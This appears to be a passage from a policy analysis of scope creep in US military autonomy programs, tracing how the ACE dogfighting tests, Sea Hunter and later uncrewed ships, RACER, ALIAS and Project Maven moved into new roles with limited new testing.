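The structural limits are the best example. Software that had won in simulation with no rule against breaking the aircraft needed one before it flew, and it also had to stay inside real airspace boundaries. Valpiani said that the work moved to live engagements only when simulations showed the software was routinely safe. He pointed out that F-16 and F/A-18 crews had suffered dozens of midair collisions over the past few decades.

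*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes this kind of safety work in more detail. It covers a planned flight in which a neural network (software that learns from examples or practice) would fly as a wingman to another aircraft. A separate monitor would take over if the network came too close to a safety limit, with a human safety pilot as a further backup. The plan restricted the test to clear weather, a set range of altitudes and a two-aircraft formation, and required the team to run every scenario in simulation first. These are all operating conditions in the sense of the five headings, and the safety argument holds only under them.

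Later flights of the X-62A tested one such protection, a filter that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the jet within its limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter passed all 14 test points (planned test conditions) flown between September 9 and 20, 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. This is good evidence that the filter works with a human pilot, but it would take more tests to show that it works as well with an AI pilot, which might push against the limits in stranger ways.

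A flight-safety review also covers only whether people can run a test without an accident, so an aircraft that harmlessly "shoots" the wrong simulated target can pass. The review can rely on protections that will not exist later, above all the safety pilots, and it approves only particular flights. In April 2024, Valpiani said there was still no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Anyone assessing a later aircraft should therefore ask what was used in place of certification.

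### Where the results went next

Officials soon applied ACE's lessons far beyond dogfights. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that they applied to "every task you could give to an autonomous system". This is roughly true of lessons about how to test, such as adding difficulty in stages and letting a pilot switch the software off, but not of the software's performance, which depends on the task. Gray did say "lesson", so he probably meant the testing methods, but a program office could easily quote him to claim that the software would perform well on other tasks.

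DARPA had planned for wider use of the aircraft. In a February 2022 notice, *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) Full-Scale Aircraft TA-4* (2022), it sought extra aircraft options that would support ACE "as well as a wider range of autonomy development needs". Sharing a test aircraft among several users is not a concern as long as each user has its own record of what it tested.

Similarly, the Air Force's VENOM program set out to adapt more F-16s as testbeds for AI. It expands testing but does not itself give the software a combat role.

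According to DARPA, the follow-on to ACE, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), extends ACE's approaches to combat beyond visual range and to uncrewed aircraft. At that distance, the software may not have accurate positions for every aircraft, so the program funds models that capture uncertainty and software that lets several aircraft act together. The Aviationist's *DARPA Awards BAE Systems $4 Million* (2024) covers one of the program's contracts. DARPA deserves some credit for treating the harder job as a new research problem instead of announcing that ACE had solved it. However, these program goals cannot count as test results.

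*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper about training such software, shows that new work is needed. It reports that the X-62A lacks real-world sensors, contested environments, non-cooperative adversaries and missions beyond air-to-air combat. The lack of sensors is particularly important because it suggests that the software in the live dogfights, like the winner in the simulator, did not have to find its opponent itself.

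A company can try to use a contest win to get a different kind of work, as Heron Systems did with Skyborg, an Air Force effort to put autonomy software on drones cheap enough to lose. Four days after its victory, Heron told Janes that it wanted a more direct role in Skyborg, where it had held only a minor subcontract for reducing technical risk. That subcontract does not show that Skyborg used the winning dogfight code.

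Other work on the X-62A did include new flights. During 2025, Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin trained software to dodge missiles in a project called Have Remy. They trained it in simplified, randomized simulations and then flew it on the X-62A, according to Aerospace America. In a statement quoted by The Aviationist (2026), Lockheed reported more than 100 test points and "robust" transfer from simulation to flight. This is the developer's assessment of its own work, and the number of test points doesn't show how many missiles the software dodged. The missiles were presumably simulated, since students were aboard. Still, the team was right in principle to fly new tests when the task changed.

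### Collaborative Combat Aircraft at the end of 2026

The largest claim concerns Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the Air Force's uncrewed jets for flying with crewed fighters. In 2024 Valpiani said that the X-62A work "directly feeds into" them. His evidence was that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall planned to fly in the X-62A. Kendall did so later that year, and neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls while the software responded to simulated threats. The flight showed that a senior official was interested in the work, but it did not transfer any technology to CCA.

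ACE's live flights also cannot have been the original reason for CCA, though they may have strengthened support for it. In April 2024, when the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build test aircraft, it said that it had announced its intention to pursue CCA just over two years earlier (U.S. Air Force's *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards*). That announcement came months before any AI flew the X-62A.

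The U.S. Air Force made its production decision on June 17, 2026. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* announced production contracts for General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, with more than 150 aircraft due by the end of the decade. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the first Ohio-built Anduril jet had left the production line by late July. In September, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reported a larger target of at least 500 aircraft by 2032.

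These aircraft have a much broader job than ACE's software did. They are meant to conduct strikes, reconnaissance and electronic warfare with minimal direction from the pilots they accompany, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The Air Force calls them "semi-autonomous", but an assessor also needs to know which targets a pilot selects, what information the pilot has, and what the aircraft may do if the radio link fails.

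The Air Force bought the aircraft before settling on the software that will make their tactical decisions. Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are competing to supply that software in two six-month rounds, and the service expects to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. Buying the two separately lets factories start work while the software improves, and lets the Air Force replace a poor software supplier without replacing the jets. But an airframe's readiness for production doesn't show that the combined system is ready for combat.

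A common, government-owned architecture is supposed to let any supplier's software move between aircraft. Because such moves would be easy, each one should trigger a new review. The contract also ties payment to operators' feedback and combat performance. This gives companies a good reason to fix problems, but problems should be found before the software is used in combat.

The program's one serious mishap so far came in April 2026, when a General Atomics YFQ-42A, the prototype of the FQ-42, crashed in California shortly after takeoff. Test flights of that model stopped for about six weeks and resumed in May with a software fix. The company's president said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the fault came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot made for the prototype.

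More X-62A dogfights would not have tested that autopilot. The crash illustrates why new aircraft need their own flights. The pause suggests that this part of the safety system worked, because the accident stopped the flying and led to a fix. The program's senior acquisition official, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, said the crash was not a factor in the decision to buy from both companies. That could be reasonable if the Air Force had already accepted the fix, but an assessor should ask to see the tests that led it to do so.

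Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, reported on December 2 that the YFQ-42 had fired the missile in an Air Force test. The AIM-120 is radar-guided and can hit targets beyond visual range, unlike the simulated guns used in 2020. The launch is new evidence that the jet can carry and release the weapon. Measuring how often the software sends a pilot a wrong target, or how often the pilot notices, would require different tests.

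### Code, people and borrowed confidence

The public record contains no clear case of ACE's dogfighting code going into a production CCA. The closest link is Shield AI, which flew software on the X-62A in 2022 and now competes to supply the CCA's main software. It also bought Heron Systems in 2021, so its CCA software could also include some AlphaDogfight code. But Shield AI may have rewritten its software since then. An assessor would need version histories and a list of reused components to establish what the two programs share, and then tests of whether those parts still work with the new sensors, aircraft and weapons.

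The transfer of people and methods is better documented. Valpiani said that the people working on ACE would lead CCA testing at Edwards. They bring experience of safety limits, rapid software changes and how simulations differ from real flight. This could well be ACE's most useful contribution, because a team that has seen software behave oddly in the air is more likely to look for it in later tests.

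Confidence from the air combat tests also spread within the Defense Department. In the 2024 CSIS interview, Turek said that DARPA can sometimes be disruptive just by showing the rest of the department that something is possible. His interviewer, Gregory Allen, responded that people in the department were still talking about the human-versus-AI contest. Showing that something is possible is a reasonable basis for funding the next experiment, but the confidence is unsupported when an official relies on success at one task in place of evidence about another.

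No public evidence indicates that the Air Force canceled a CCA test because ACE had gone well. It held a competition, flew the new aircraft and announced its decisions. On that record, the move from ACE to CCA is an openly declared expansion, and calling it scope creep would be premature, though some of the evidence to support it is still to come. That could change if units use the aircraft in operations before anyone has tested the chosen software in the roles they assign it.

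| Heading | ACE as described in 2019 | X-62A dogfights, 2023 | CCA as planned in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Automate close-range maneuvering to build pilots' trust | Defensive, offensive and nose-to-nose maneuvers | Strikes, reconnaissance and electronic warfare beside crewed fighters |
| Operating conditions | Simulation, then small drones, then full-size aircraft | Test range; no real-world sensors or live weapons | "Highly contested" airspace, with live weapons |
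| Targets or people affected | One opposing aircraft at first | Crews of the two jets | Enemy forces, friendly pilots and anyone near a target |
| Human role | Instructor pilots aboard monitor the software | Two safety pilots aboard can disengage it | Pilots in other aircraft give minimal direction |
| Consequence of error | Blank | Collision or structural damage (inferred) | Wrong target struck, collision or lost aircraft (inferred) |

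New tests, done in large part for flight safety, supported the move from the first column to the second. Only some entries in the third column have new evidence. Both companies' aircraft have flown, and one has launched a missile. Have Remy added missile-evasion flights, but on a different aircraft with people aboard. The change with the weakest support is in the human role, which went from two pilots who could switch the software off to a pilot in another jet who is also busy flying. Before a unit relies on the CCA in combat, the Air Force should test the chosen software with a pilot in that role, using real sensors and uncooperative opponents.

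## Finding a change of mission when ships and ground vehicles pass to the services

A ship or truck can change missions more easily than the dogfighting software could, because a new owner can add a different payload without changing the software that steers. The old driving tests still look relevant, and in part they are. To find the change of mission, an assessor has to follow the vehicle from owner to owner and record whether each one passed on the vehicle, its software, or only the idea.

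### A ship for following submarines

In 2010 DARPA started the Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) program. DARPA wanted an uncrewed ship that could track quiet diesel-electric submarines around the world, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Unmanned surface vessel able to track quiet enemy submarines* (2010). A supervisor on shore would set the goals and check on the ship over an intermittent communications link. The ship would avoid collisions, run its own sensors and choose tactics based on what the submarine did.

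In its solicitation for the later phases, *ASW Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) Phases 2 through 4* (2011), DARPA asked for a vessel that can keep a "continuous overt trail of threat submarines". "Overt" means that the ship doesn't try to hide. Following a submarine openly is demanding but doesn't require a weapon.

Only one of the notice's three objectives concerns submarines, though. The other two are to build an experimental ship on the assumption that nobody ever steps aboard, and to show that such a ship can deploy by itself with little supervision, "to enable a new class of maritime system". A later owner who wanted the ship for something else could fairly cite that phrase, but it is an aspiration, since the notice names no other job for the new class.

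### What officials said about arming it

DARPA christened the ship Sea Hunter in Portland, Oregon, on April 7, 2016. It was 130 feet long and carried no weapons, according to VOA Learning English's *US Military Christens Self-driving Warship* (2016). By then the list of potential missions had grown to include work against mines, according to DARPA (2016). The ship's purpose was still open, and the agency's director, Arati Prabhakar, said that DARPA would spend the next two years working out the "first few missions" with the Navy.

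Robert Work, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told the audience that the ship could perhaps carry four or six missiles and asked them to imagine 50 such warships under one commander, as Pellerin (2016) reported for the Pentagon's news service. Work also told reporters that humans would make any decision to use offensive lethal force, according to a Reuters story carried by gCaptain.

This shows that a senior official was thinking about missiles for Sea Hunter nearly two years before the ship left DARPA, although it did not amount to a program to arm the ship. The idea should not have come as a surprise later.

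Work wanted the ship to demonstrate its range, confirm its daily operating cost and prove safe to operate before it was used more widely. Those are sensible tests of a vehicle, but a ship could pass all of them without anybody learning whether it could launch a missile safely or keep a commander informed enough to decide on a launch.

His promise about human decisions was also hard to reconcile with the design. DARPA had planned for a distant supervisor and an intermittent link, which is fine for a ship that trails a submarine and reports back. But a person who has to approve a missile launch needs the link at the moment of decision, along with current information about the target and whatever is near it. Arming the ship would therefore have changed the human role considerably, even if the steering software stayed the same.

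It is easy to see why people kept thinking of new jobs for it. Work said the prototype cost $23 million and that later ships would cost $15,000 or $20,000 a day to run, against $700,000 for a destroyer. (The daily figure was a forecast for after the Navy had tested the ship and bought several.)

### A new owner and a new name

In January 2018 DARPA handed Sea Hunter to the Office of Naval Research, which called it the Medium Displacement Unmanned Surface Vehicle, replacing a name that described a mission with one that describes a size. A name change proves nothing by itself, but an assessor can find it in minutes, and it is a good reason to ask whether the declared use changed too.

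DARPA's *ACTUV "Sea Hunter" Prototype Transitions to Office of Naval Research* (2018) reports that between February and September 2017 the ship passed three increasingly difficult tests of whether it could follow the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. It also carried equipment for countering mines in August 2017, and took part in a joint test with a DARPA project on towed, airborne payloads. DARPA called the ability to switch payloads a key element of the design.

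The announcement calls the submarine program a success but mentions no test in which the ship trailed a submarine. Such a test may have been secret. If none took place, then when Sea Hunter left DARPA there was better evidence that it could handle general navigation than that it could trail submarines, the job it was built to do, and a new owner would naturally build on the navigation.

The Navy researchers planned to automate the processing of sensor data and to develop "new mission-specific autonomous behaviors" quickly. These behaviors deserve more attention than the payloads because they change what the ship does on its own, whereas a new container on deck can, at least in principle, be added without changing the steering software. The War Zone's *Navy’s Sea Hunter Drone Ship Is Getting A New Owner* (2018) already listed submarine hunting, mine hunting and service as a floating communications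 node among the possible roles.

### The missile came from another ship

The Pentagon launched a missile from the uncrewed vessel Ranger, not from Sea Hunter. Ranger is a former commercial supply ship about 59 meters long. The ship belonged to Ghost Fleet Overlord, a project of the Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new uses for existing military equipment.

In early September 2021, the Department of Defense released a short video in which a four-cell launcher built into a container rises from Ranger's rear deck and fires one SM-6, a missile that can hit aircraft or ships. Scott's *SCO fires SM-6 from LUSV prototype* reports that the test probably took place in late 2020 and that a third party supplied the targeting data. The department called the work "game-changing" in a post quoted by The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Tests Anti-Ship Missile Launcher on an Unmanned Vessel*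 (2021), but gave no test objectives.

The launch is decent evidence that a ship of Ranger's size can carry the launcher and survive firing it, but it doesn't show that Ranger could find or identify a target, because the targeting data came from elsewhere. An assessor would also want to know who sent the firing command, whether anyone was aboard, and what the launcher, once raised, would have done if the link had failed.

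Overlord's navigation results were more detailed. The US Navy's *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (2021) reports that the program's second vessel, Nomad, sailed 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to the West Coast, 98 percent of them in autonomous mode. People steered it through the Panama Canal. The remaining 2 percent is about 88 nautical miles, roughly twice the canal's length, so they must also have steered elsewhere, perhaps in the approaches. The share of distance is a flattering measure for a ship because most of an ocean is empty. It would be more useful to know how many times a person had to take over, and why.

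The Strategic Capabilities Office planned to give both vessels to a Navy squadron in San Diego in early 2022. Seapower Magazine's *SCO Plans for Overlord USV Transfer to Navy in January* (2021) describes the squadron's task as maturing the technology and working out how to use it, so here too the new owner would have to decide what a working vehicle was for.

### Defiant, and parts that outlive their programs

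DARPA returned to the idea of a ship with no provision for people in its No Manning Required Ship program, NOMARS, which produced the vessel Defiant. The agency's director, Stephen Winchell, said the program mainly aimed for a vessel that small shipyards around the country could build and maintain, as reported in GovCIO Media & Research's *DARPA Chief Outlines Unmanned Military Tech Advancements* (2025). He also said that year that "the real focus of it was not on the autonomy stack", meaning the software that runs the ship, which suggests that NOMARS was not a direct continuation of ACTUV.

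Defiant was still in testing at the time. Successful tests would support buying many ships of that design but would add little to the case for letting uncrewed ships make harder decisions. An official who cites "DARPA's uncrewed ships" as a group can easily confuse the two arguments.

Winchell also said that about 70 percent of DARPA's programs miss their targets and that people often reuse what is left. He gave the example of a canceled cargo seaplane whose sensor and autonomy work could go elsewhere. This is a sensible use of public money, but a new program can inherit a component from one that failed. The new owner should find out whether the component contributed to the failure.

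### The Navy's current plans

The Navy spent some years developing separate medium and large uncrewed ships. According to The Cipher Brief, Admiral Daryl Caudle, now the head of the Navy, told senators in 2025 that the large ship had been "an exquisite single-mission vessel" that was too restricted and too expensive. Its narrow declared use had become a reason to drop it, even though a narrow use makes an assessor's work easier.

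Its replacement, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, had "attack" in its name. In July 2025, the Navy solicited vessels that could carry containers the size of one of its missile launchers, according to Defense News' *Navy calls for fast attack surface drones that could carry missiles*. Depending on the container, a vessel's mission could range from surveillance to long-range strikes, according to The War Zone's *Navy Unmasks Its Vision For Fleet Of Uncrewed Modular Surface Attack Craft*.

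The Navy canceled that competition within a year and started another, for a "family" of medium uncrewed vessels. Rebecca Gassler, who buys the Navy's robotic systems, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, who directs surface warfare, explained the change to a Senate subcommittee in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026). They said that after years of testing prototypes like the Overlord vessels and Sea Hunter, the technology was mature enough for the Navy to skip further government-funded prototyping and go directly to a competitive market. The new ships would carry containers with sensors, communication relays, supplies or weapons, and the Navy could expose them to more risk than crewed ships. Their tasks would include scouting, screening, harassment and attrition.

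The public record from the earlier prototypes supports that claim of maturity for long voyages and collision rules, but much less for harassment or attrition.

The Navy did test the new companies' vessels. According to Seapower Magazine's *U.S. Navy Announces Seven Companies Selected for MUSV Marketplace At-Sea Demonstrations* (2026), a company whose vessel passed would get $15 million and could then receive a production order. On September 29, 2026 the Navy announced orders for 30 vessels, ten each from Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic, at an average of $40 million.

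*Navy to procure 30 robotic ships at an average cost of $40M* (Harper, 2026) reports that the sea tests assessed how well each vessel perceived its surroundings, followed the collision rules and completed a long mission. Caudle welcomed the ships as a platform for "rapidly integrating new sensors, weapons, and other mission payloads". The tests cover the platform, but each weapon will need its own evidence.

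It would also help to know how hard the tests were to pass. Ceder (2026), in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*, reports that all seven companies completed them. Harper names three losing companies that will receive $15 million, but not the fourth, Birdon. Birdon may have completed the tests without passing, or there may be another explanation, and knowing the pass mark would settle which.

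Seahawk, Sea Hunter's sister ship from the contractor Leidos, joined the operational fleet on April 14, 2026, according to SOFX's *US Navy Names Seven Contractors for At-Sea MUSV Prototype Testing* (2026). Seapower Magazine's *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026), a company press release, places Seahawk with the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts. The Navy confirmed in October that a midsize uncrewed vessel had sailed with that group, the first to deploy with a carrier, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026). Leidos did not win any of the production orders.

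| Step | What it shares with Sea Hunter | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to Navy research, 2018 | Ship and software | The same vessel, with new behaviors planned |
| Missile launch from Ranger, shown in 2021 | Concept; software unclear | A converted supply ship under another sponsor, though Leidos worked on both designs |
| Defiant, in testing in 2025 | Concept | A new hull, with little focus on autonomy |
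| Seahawk with a carrier group, 2026 | Related hull and probably software | A sister ship from the same contractor |
| 30 vessels ordered in 2026 | Concept | Other builders; HII uses its own control system |

The software entries are the least certain. Defense Daily's *Leidos Stays Mum During Navy MASC USV Review* reports that Leidos was combining the Sea Hunter and Overlord designs for a later bid, so code may well have moved between them, though only version histories could confirm it.

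No public evidence shows that anyone put missiles on Sea Hunter. Most of the later ships are different systems, and the Navy announced their wider roles in advance, so the whole sequence from submarine trailing to armed, modular ships is not scope creep in one system. The belief that uncrewed ships work was mostly what carried over, and the weak point is that people applied confidence gained from one ship to the next.

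Defenders of modular ships reasonably respond that the ship's software only steers it, while the combat systems are in a container it carries. The Navy can therefore approve each container separately, and rules already exist for arming a platform in service. This arrangement would be tidy, and it is better than redesigning a ship for every mission.

Approving the ship and the missile container separately could miss problems that arise when navigation and weapons affect each other. A collision is more serious when the ship carries missiles, and an enemy has more reason to board or jam it. The launcher may also need the ship to hold a heading when the collision rules require it to turn, so somebody has to decide in advance which takes priority.

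### Two accidents with Navy drone boats

Accidents in 2025 involving boats much smaller than Sea Hunter showed how much can go wrong in the connections between separately built parts. The fullest account comes from Reuters, which obtained videos and spoke to a dozen people familiar with the program.

In July, a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* (2025) reports that the second boat approached at high speed and continued on its course afterwards.

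The other accident, some weeks earlier, came closer to killing someone. A support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The account is plausible but unconfirmed, as the Navy and both boat builders declined to comment.

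If the account is right, the towing accident is the more instructive one, because people tend to assume that towing is safe and that the autonomy is off or irrelevant during it. An assessor filling in "people affected" for a reconnaissance boat would probably list enemy sailors and passing fishermen but leave out whoever is handling the towline. The record should cover launch, towing and recovery as well as the mission, and testers should check that a boat under tow ignores commands to accelerate.

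The reported consequences were mostly contractual and organizational. Two of Reuters' sources said the Defense Innovation Unit had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris defended its product's safety. Four people said the Navy office buying the boats was under review because of a series of setbacks and might close. The Pentagon said only that it tested drones in a "competitive and iterative approach".

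None of this identifies a technical fix. After the YFQ-42A crash, the manufacturer named the faulty autopilot, and test flights resumed with new software. An assessor should likewise ask what the Navy changed in the drone boats' software or towing procedure, and which test showed that the change worked. These questions are more urgent because of Saronic's success in the 2026 competition. Its new ship is a different vessel, but the company should be able to say how much software the ship shares with the boat in the collision.

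### Who is responsible for the declared use?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Navy manages these systems. *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), published on June 15, summarizes a classified GAO report from March 2025. GAO reported that senior leadership was inconsistent and priorities kept shifting. The Navy largely organized requirements, funding and purchasing by domain (air, surface or undersea), so autonomous systems competed for funds with ships and aircraft that already had priority. Officials told GAO that unclear responsibilities caused inefficiency and confusion.

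GAO was worried about speed, and warned that the Navy might not meet the fleet's urgent needs. It did not set out to study scope creep, but its findings are relevant because when it is unclear who is responsible for a system, it is probably also unclear who should notice that its use has changed.

All three of GAO's recommendations were still open in June. GAO wants the Navy to manage autonomous systems as one portfolio, plan for faster and more iterative development, and define who does what. The Navy agreed orally in March 2025. In December 2025 it created the office that Gassler now leads, which is meant to bring together 47 separate programs, according to Military Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*. Reuters had reported the review of the older buying office months earlier, but there is no public sign that the drone boat accidents caused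 the reorganization.

GAO also favors capabilities that work across many platforms. This is probably right on cost, but it will make drift harder to spot, because the same software could run on a boat, a submarine and an aircraft at once. A single portfolio office would at least be well placed to keep one record of every platform that uses a piece of software and the tests done on each.

### RACER, from driving to clearing mines

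On land, DARPA transfers the software itself. Its RACER program (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) produced off-road driving software that companies and military units can install on different vehicles. The software works without GPS or a route mapped in advance. DARPA announced on January 14, 2026 that the program had finished its tests and was ready for transition, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026).

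The announcement describes RACER's speeds as "mission-relevant", which is hard to check. DARPA had given figures for trials in Texas in late 2023, when its smaller vehicles drove 3 to 10 miles at a time with nobody aboard, at up to 30 miles per hour. Those are respectable results for rough country, but judging them also requires knowing how often a vehicle got stuck or a person had to step in.

Stuart Young, the program manager, suggested that robots could replace scouts who now go 12 or 15 kilometers (7 to 9 miles) into enemy territory. The longer Texas runs covered enough distance for the trip out but not the return. In November 2025, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment tried something similar at Fort Irwin, California, using RACER vehicles for long-range reconnaissance while playing the enemy in a training exercise. A sergeant said the system was "working very well for what we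 need it to". His opinion is useful because he had to do a job with the system, but it is one user's view of one exercise.

A month earlier, DARPA had taken a bigger step with the Army's III Armored Corps and 36th Engineer Brigade. It put the software on a heavy tracked vehicle and paired it with the M58 mine-clearing line charge, a rope of explosives about 100 meters long. A rocket pulls the charge across a minefield, and the explosion opens a lane for the troops behind. Defence Blog reports that the Army used the combination "to autonomously clear a lane through a minefield".

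RACER's earlier tests are good evidence that the vehicle can drive to the edge of a minefield, but much weaker evidence that it can then stop in the right place and point in the right direction. Direction matters because a line charge fired at a slant clears a lane that the troops may not follow. An error of a few meters would hardly matter on a reconnaissance run, but here it could put a crew on top of a mine. The new task therefore needed measurements of position and heading at the moment of firing, preferably over many attempts and on ground as churned up as it would be in battle.

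The word "autonomously" also left the firing command unclear. It could mean that the vehicle drove itself and a soldier fired the line charge, or that software did both. If a soldier fires the charge, the safety case rests largely on that soldier being able to see that nobody is near the lane, so testers should check what the soldier can see. Line charges also sometimes fail to explode. Engineers have a procedure for this with a crewed vehicle, but with a robot someone may have to walk up to the vehicle, which would undo much of the benefit of using one.

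Young said the demonstration "proved" what the technology can do. Before sending troops down the lane, the Army would also need to know how often the technology fails, which one success cannot establish.

DARPA says RACER's software can adapt to new terrain in about a day, while earlier systems took weeks of retraining. This helps a unit that has just arrived somewhere unfamiliar, but the adapted software may behave differently from the version that passed the tests. A re-review trigger could require a short, fixed set of drives after each adaptation, before the vehicle goes near people or carries explosives.

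RACER's software has no single next owner who could be asked for all this. DARPA is offering it to military units and private industry, and two companies that grew out of the research, Field AI and Overland AI, are developing versions for work such as farming, mining and construction. A military unit that later buys from one of them could get software derived from RACER without any of RACER's test records.

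### ALIAS and the rules for aircraft

The scope of DARPA's ALIAS program (Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System) widened at least as much. It began in 2014 as a removable kit that would add automation to existing aircraft so they could fly with smaller crews. On February 5, 2022, a Black Hawk helicopter with the system flew for 30 minutes at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with nobody aboard. That October, it carried medical supplies and cargo in Arizona, again without a crew.

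Going from a smaller crew to none removes the last person who can take the controls. The developer, Sikorsky, first flew the automated Black Hawk with pilots aboard, which let the team find faults while someone could still take over.

Aircraft also come under airworthiness rules, which give an assessor a re-review trigger that the histories of Sea Hunter and RACER mostly lack. A military airworthiness approval covers a particular configuration of an aircraft, flown within stated limits. If engineers change the flight controls or take out the pilots, the old approval no longer fits, and an authority has to look at the evidence again before the aircraft flies, whether or not anyone thinks the mission has changed. Ships and ground vehicles have safety reviews too, but it is easier to add equipment to them, such as a container bolted to a ship's deck, and keep operating without a new review.

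The Navy and Army could adopt the principle without the same paperwork. An approval for an uncrewed ship could name the software version, the permitted payloads and the minimum quality of the communications link, and lapse if any of them changed. This would add delay, which GAO and Navy leaders already consider the main problem, so the list of changes that trigger a review would have to be short.

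Airworthiness review can also miss a change of mission, because it deals mainly with whether the aircraft can fly safely. A cargo helicopter that is fit to fly without a crew between two bases may be equally fit to fly to a landing zone full of wounded soldiers. But the new mission also depends on whether the helicopter's software can tell clear ground from ground with people lying on it, which the Army would have to test separately.

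## Tracing how Project Maven's software moved from video analysis to targeting

The role of Project Maven's software changed as people connected more data and more users to it. Because it was software, there was no airframe approval to lapse and no new missile launcher for sailors to notice on deck. An assessor can still trace most of the steps through memos, contracts and officials' public remarks.

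### A memo about drone video

Robert Work, who had talked about putting missiles on Sea Hunter a year earlier, signed Maven's founding memo on April 26, 2017. The memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), created a team whose first task was to help analysts process drone video for the campaign against ISIS. The team's software would detect and classify objects in the video and alert analysts to them.

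Work expected that if the first efforts succeeded, the team would put similar technology into "other defense intelligence mission areas". Under the five headings, this counts as an aspiration, and it stays within intelligence work. He also hoped for better military decision-making, which could cover almost any use, but he wrote nothing about sending targets to a gun crew or an aircraft. An assessor would have little to enter under the human role and nothing under the consequence of error.

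Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the team, said that year that the software would start with 38 classes of objects, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. He hoped it would let one analyst do the work of two or three, and said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". His forecast about the technology didn't limit what the Pentagon might do once the technology improved.

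The team began with six people and soon had its algorithms in use against ISIS, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported.

### What Google promised

In March 2018 the public learned that Google was supplying some of the technology. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2018) that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". Thousands of employees objected in a letter to Google's chief executive. UPI (2018) reported that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had already tried to reassure staff that the technology would not operate drones.

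The digital rights group EFF argued that flagging people or objects for review would in some cases lead to missile strikes. This could be true even if Google was right about what the software put on a screen, because EFF was describing what the military might do after someone looked at it. Whether the software has a safety-critical role depends on that later use.

Google's "non-offensive" promise was also limited because the company could describe its own product but had little say over how the Pentagon used the output. Google declined to renew the contract, as *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) recounts, and the data company Palantir became Maven's main industry partner. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have adopted "non-offensive" as a limit of its own, so the promise seems to have lapsed when Google left.

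### From intelligence analysts to the artillery

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) gives the most detailed public account of what happened next, drawing on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on observation of a development exercise in June 2023. The Army had first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with Maven, but Cukor was more interested in connecting intelligence with operations. He found allies in the XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice. General Erik Kurilla commanded the corps at the time, and Colonel Joe O'Callaghan led the work on artillery.

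The corps developed the Maven Smart System through an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the headquarters basement, according to the Department of War, and grew until units were firing live rounds at practice targets. One of the corps's generals said at an August 2024 conference that the original idea was to have AI identify potential targets and then "digitally pass those targets to a shooter" (MeriTalk, 2024).

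This was probably the most important change in Maven's history. A wrong label had previously gone to an analyst, who might or might not pass it on, but now it could reach people preparing to fire. Probasco reports that the change caused tension between the intelligence and artillery communities over needs, working methods and funding, partly because it took money from the intelligence community's original plans. She doesn't describe anyone asking whether tests of the video software supported its use for artillery, but her study was about how the corps built the system, so such a review could have happened without appearing in it.

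The contracts made it easy to change direction. A broad agency announcement supplied 70 percent of the funding and let O'Callaghan set goals instead of fixed requirements. Kurilla judged progress by how efficient targeting became. This approach worked very well for building software soldiers wanted, but it left fewer documents in which anyone had to state a new purpose. The Pentagon's inspector general praised the team's contract management in 2022 and mainly recommended that the team document its processes better.

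There was also real testing. Developers delivered changes in 90-day cycles tied to exercises, and the program hired a company, MORSE Corporation, to evaluate the software continuously. Soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Some operators switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. That's encouraging, but it relies on the operator noticing. Probasco gives no error rates, so an outsider can't tell how bad the output had become by then. (A rate would also need to come with how common real targets were in the test.)

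### More commands, more users and NATO

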